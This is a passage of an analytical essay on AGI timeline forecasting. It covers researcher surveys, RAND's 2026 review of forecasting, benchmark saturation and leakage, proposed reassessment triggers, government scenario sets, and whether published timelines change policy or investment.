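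*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. The median forecast was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, which had been conducted little more than a year before. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. The third survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, so the two groups of researchers are not perfectly comparable. In RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues point out that 2047 is still roughly two decades away, so the old habit of predicting AGI about two decades ahead may persist.

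The question about full automation of labour produced much later dates, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions, though Sarma and colleagues suggest that this one also depends on businesses adopting the technology. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every job, so the two answers should be close together. The 69-year gap in 2023 suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

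The 2023 survey seems to be the latest in the series with published results. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". A median from 2023 is a poor guide to what researchers think in late 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a newer panel of experts in November 2025. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A reader objected that the institute had instead asked what share of the panel would eventually say that this scenario was the closest match. An expert who was sure progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of a divided panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report.

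The panel also disagreed about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof as correct. The experts who gave the higher probability look more accurate on this question, but one outcome is weak evidence of who will be right about AGI.

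Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a larger comparison, divided forecasters by whether they expected human-level AI by 2030. The two groups predicted 2025 progress about equally well. Someone can therefore forecast next year's test scores well and be badly wrong about AGI, or the reverse.

### RAND's review

Sarma and colleagues wrote their review between October and December 2025. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text from the lead researcher's outlines, and the human authors checked and revised the drafts over dozens of exchanges. They found outdated facts, overconfident claims and references to papers that did not exist, so each author checked every reference.

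They saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction. But the review repeats Armstrong and Sotala's claim about experts, ten years after the pair accepted that it was wrong. Checking the reference would not have revealed the error, because the original paper does make the claim.

The review traces most disagreement about timelines to three questions:

- **Capability.** Can developers reach AGI by giving today's methods more computing power and data, or do they need new ideas? Some sceptics go further and doubt that current AI could invent the methods that would replace it. Both sides expect scores on standard tests to keep rising, so Sarma and colleagues would look at whether models trained at a cost of $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems.
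- **Diffusion.** How quickly would AGI change the economy? ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools while believing they were 20% faster. That result predates the much stronger coding agents of 2026.
- **Takeoff.** How quickly would AI improve after reaching human level? Progress might be gradual enough for outsiders to see it coming, or AI might compress years of research into months inside a company. Shortages of hardware, data or ideas could also keep progress slow even if AI did all the research.

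People who answer these questions differently can sound as if they disagree when they don't. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Sarma and colleagues also rate how robust different signals about timelines are:

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power does not guarantee more ability |
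| Investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters are not a representative group |
| Scaling laws, which relate computing power and data to performance | Medium | They may break if methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions matter a lot |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Different disciplines disagree |

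The ratings describe how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts AGI. The high rating for the shift in forecasts seems generous. Sarma and colleagues say several independent methods show the shift, but they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. Forecasts from a survey of researchers, a prediction website and a model of computing power can all shift because the same people were impressed by the same new system. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, often changing rapidly after major releases.

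### Weak instruments

Many forecasts depend on benchmarks, and Sarma and colleagues found that these soon become less useful. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was hard for AI in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the level of human experts, and many later models scored nearly the same, so the test was little use for comparing them. Some scores may also have been too high because the questions had leaked into the training data. In one experiment, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time.

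The review recommended FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, as a test that should last much longer. The news site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which was then 14 months old. This result supports the review's general finding more than its recommendation of FrontierMath.

FrontierMath also shows that a test may not be independent of the companies whose models it measures. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced a new model's score. The version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Sarma and colleagues want organisations outside the leading companies to run the tests, keep some questions secret and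 replace them often.

Forecasting models have had even less outside checking. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic attempts to reproduce the most influential ones or look for coding errors in them. Such errors can distort results, as when a bug made one AI 2027 forecast about nine months too early.

The hardest problem is assessing calibration, or whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can do this for AGI forecasts because AGI has not arrived, or at least there is no consensus that it has. AI researchers know the technology, while professional forecasters know how to handle probabilities, and there is no evidence about which matters more. The review suggests holding tournaments on questions that will be settled within six to 24 months. In one experiment from 2021 to 2023, professional forecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks by more than anyone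 else. They did so again in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved.

Short-range forecasts of AI can still be accurate. The review cites an October 2025 projection that language models would match the best human forecasters around late 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between teams of professionals and bots on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The projection was close, although it used a different set of questions.

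### Two triggers, checked against 2026

Given these weaknesses, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, just as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They say governments should choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, then decide in advance what evidence would make them reassess.

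Different policies need different kinds of evidence. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so security measures should be based on what a model can do, even before its release. Governments can wait for actual job losses before helping displaced workers, but only if they have already built the programmes to deliver that help.

The review gives two examples of events that should make people doubt long timelines.

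The first trigger, AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, is probably close but has not clearly been met. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), METR found that by February 2026 the best models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. A task of two 40-hour weeks is 2.7 doublings longer. At the rates METR has measured, models would take between nine and a half and 19 months to reach that length, which means between about December 2026 and September 2027. They would still fail half the time, on tasks that are tidier than most real projects. At OpenAI, people also still had to step in on many much shorter tasks.

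The second trigger is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for far more hours than its researchers worked, but they did very little of the high-level planning. AI has therefore met the trigger if research is measured in hours, but not if it is measured by who decides what to study. Sarma and colleagues did not choose between such measures.

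They also warn that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup is better evidence of acceleration, and it led the AI 2027 forecasters to reassess in November without waiting for either trigger.

Sarma and colleagues don't want their indicators to work as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, because they think it is too hard to know in advance what a threshold will mean. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. This is a reasonable objection to automatic rules, but a government could still commit to a review within, say, 30 days and name the official who must lead it, since a trigger for reassessment is otherwise easy to ignore.

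### Scenario sets for governments

Some governments and think tanks write several scenarios instead of choosing one timeline. The Government Office for Science developed its first set in 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts and identified five factors that were both important and very uncertain. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Officials removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

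The 2026 edition has six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, what it does to jobs and how well countries cooperate. It describes five versions of 2030:

- **Slow Burn:** progress slows, few organisations adopt AI, and security measures contain most harms.
- **Open Frontier:** progress slows, but many people use AI and security measures struggle.
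- **Augmented Growth:** progress continues, people remain involved in most tasks, and the economy booms.
- **Transformation Economy:** progress continues at a similar pace, but AI replaces many workers and most of the profits go overseas.
- **Take-Off:** AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and developers neglect safety as they race.

The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and ask what would change. A retraining scheme might work well in Augmented Growth, where there are new jobs to train for, but fail in Transformation Economy. Comparing the two is useful because AI is about equally capable in both.

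The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method. It began with 25 factors and kept nine, each defined as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The centre discarded those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. The centre's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion.

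The centre ruled out an arms race between the US and China before AI had automated AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI such a high priority before then. This left out the case in which both countries race towards a breakthrough that never comes, which anyone worried that forecasts could start a race would want to study.

Neither organisation gives probabilities for its scenarios. This keeps officials from preparing only for the most likely future, but they still have to decide how much to spend on each one. Dates can help them narrow the choice. In the centre's Plateau scenario, AI progress levels off by late 2026 because data and investment run short. That has not happened, so officials can now give that version much less weight.

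A set of scenarios is less likely than AI 2027 to make readers focus on a single rival or year, but the sets are not fully independent of AI 2027. Two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, were among the experts who advised the centre, and the centre used AI 2027's projections of computing power to set upper limits for its own projections.

### Do published timelines change what people do?

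Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation seem more urgent. Their only worked example is Moore's Law, which had an industry-wide roadmap behind it. There is much less evidence that AGI forecasts have these effects.

The best-documented effects of forecasts and scenarios are on other planning documents, as in the centre's use of AI 2027. Anthropic's safety roadmap also combines a timeline for automated research with a schedule for safety work, although the company made both.

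In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This suggests that a believable timeline could change a real decision, although the participants did not have to fund their policies or answer to voters.

Evidence about government policy is weaker. The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its scenarios widely to test policies, but the introduction to the new edition does not name a policy that changed as a result. In a March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The submission shows that a forecast reached officials, but not that it affected the plan, which the White House published that July. AI Impacts notes that its first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in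 2017, but this attention does not show whether anyone acted on the survey.

AGI forecasts plausibly affect funding, but the effect is hard to isolate. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend a combined total of more than $300 billion in 2025, much of it on AI infrastructure. Sarma and colleagues see circular reasoning in which companies predict AGI soon, invest accordingly, and then treat the investment as support for the prediction. But a company might spend as much because it fears losing customers to a rival, whatever it thinks about AGI.

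The claim that one company's published date makes its rivals work faster is still conjecture. It fits the race models, but no developer seems to have said publicly that it sped up for this reason, and few would want to admit it. A rise in spending after a forecast wouldn't settle the question, because an impressive new model can both raise spending and bring forecasts forward. Better evidence would be a board paper or budget request in which a company gives a rival's date as its reason for buying more chips or shortening a safety test.
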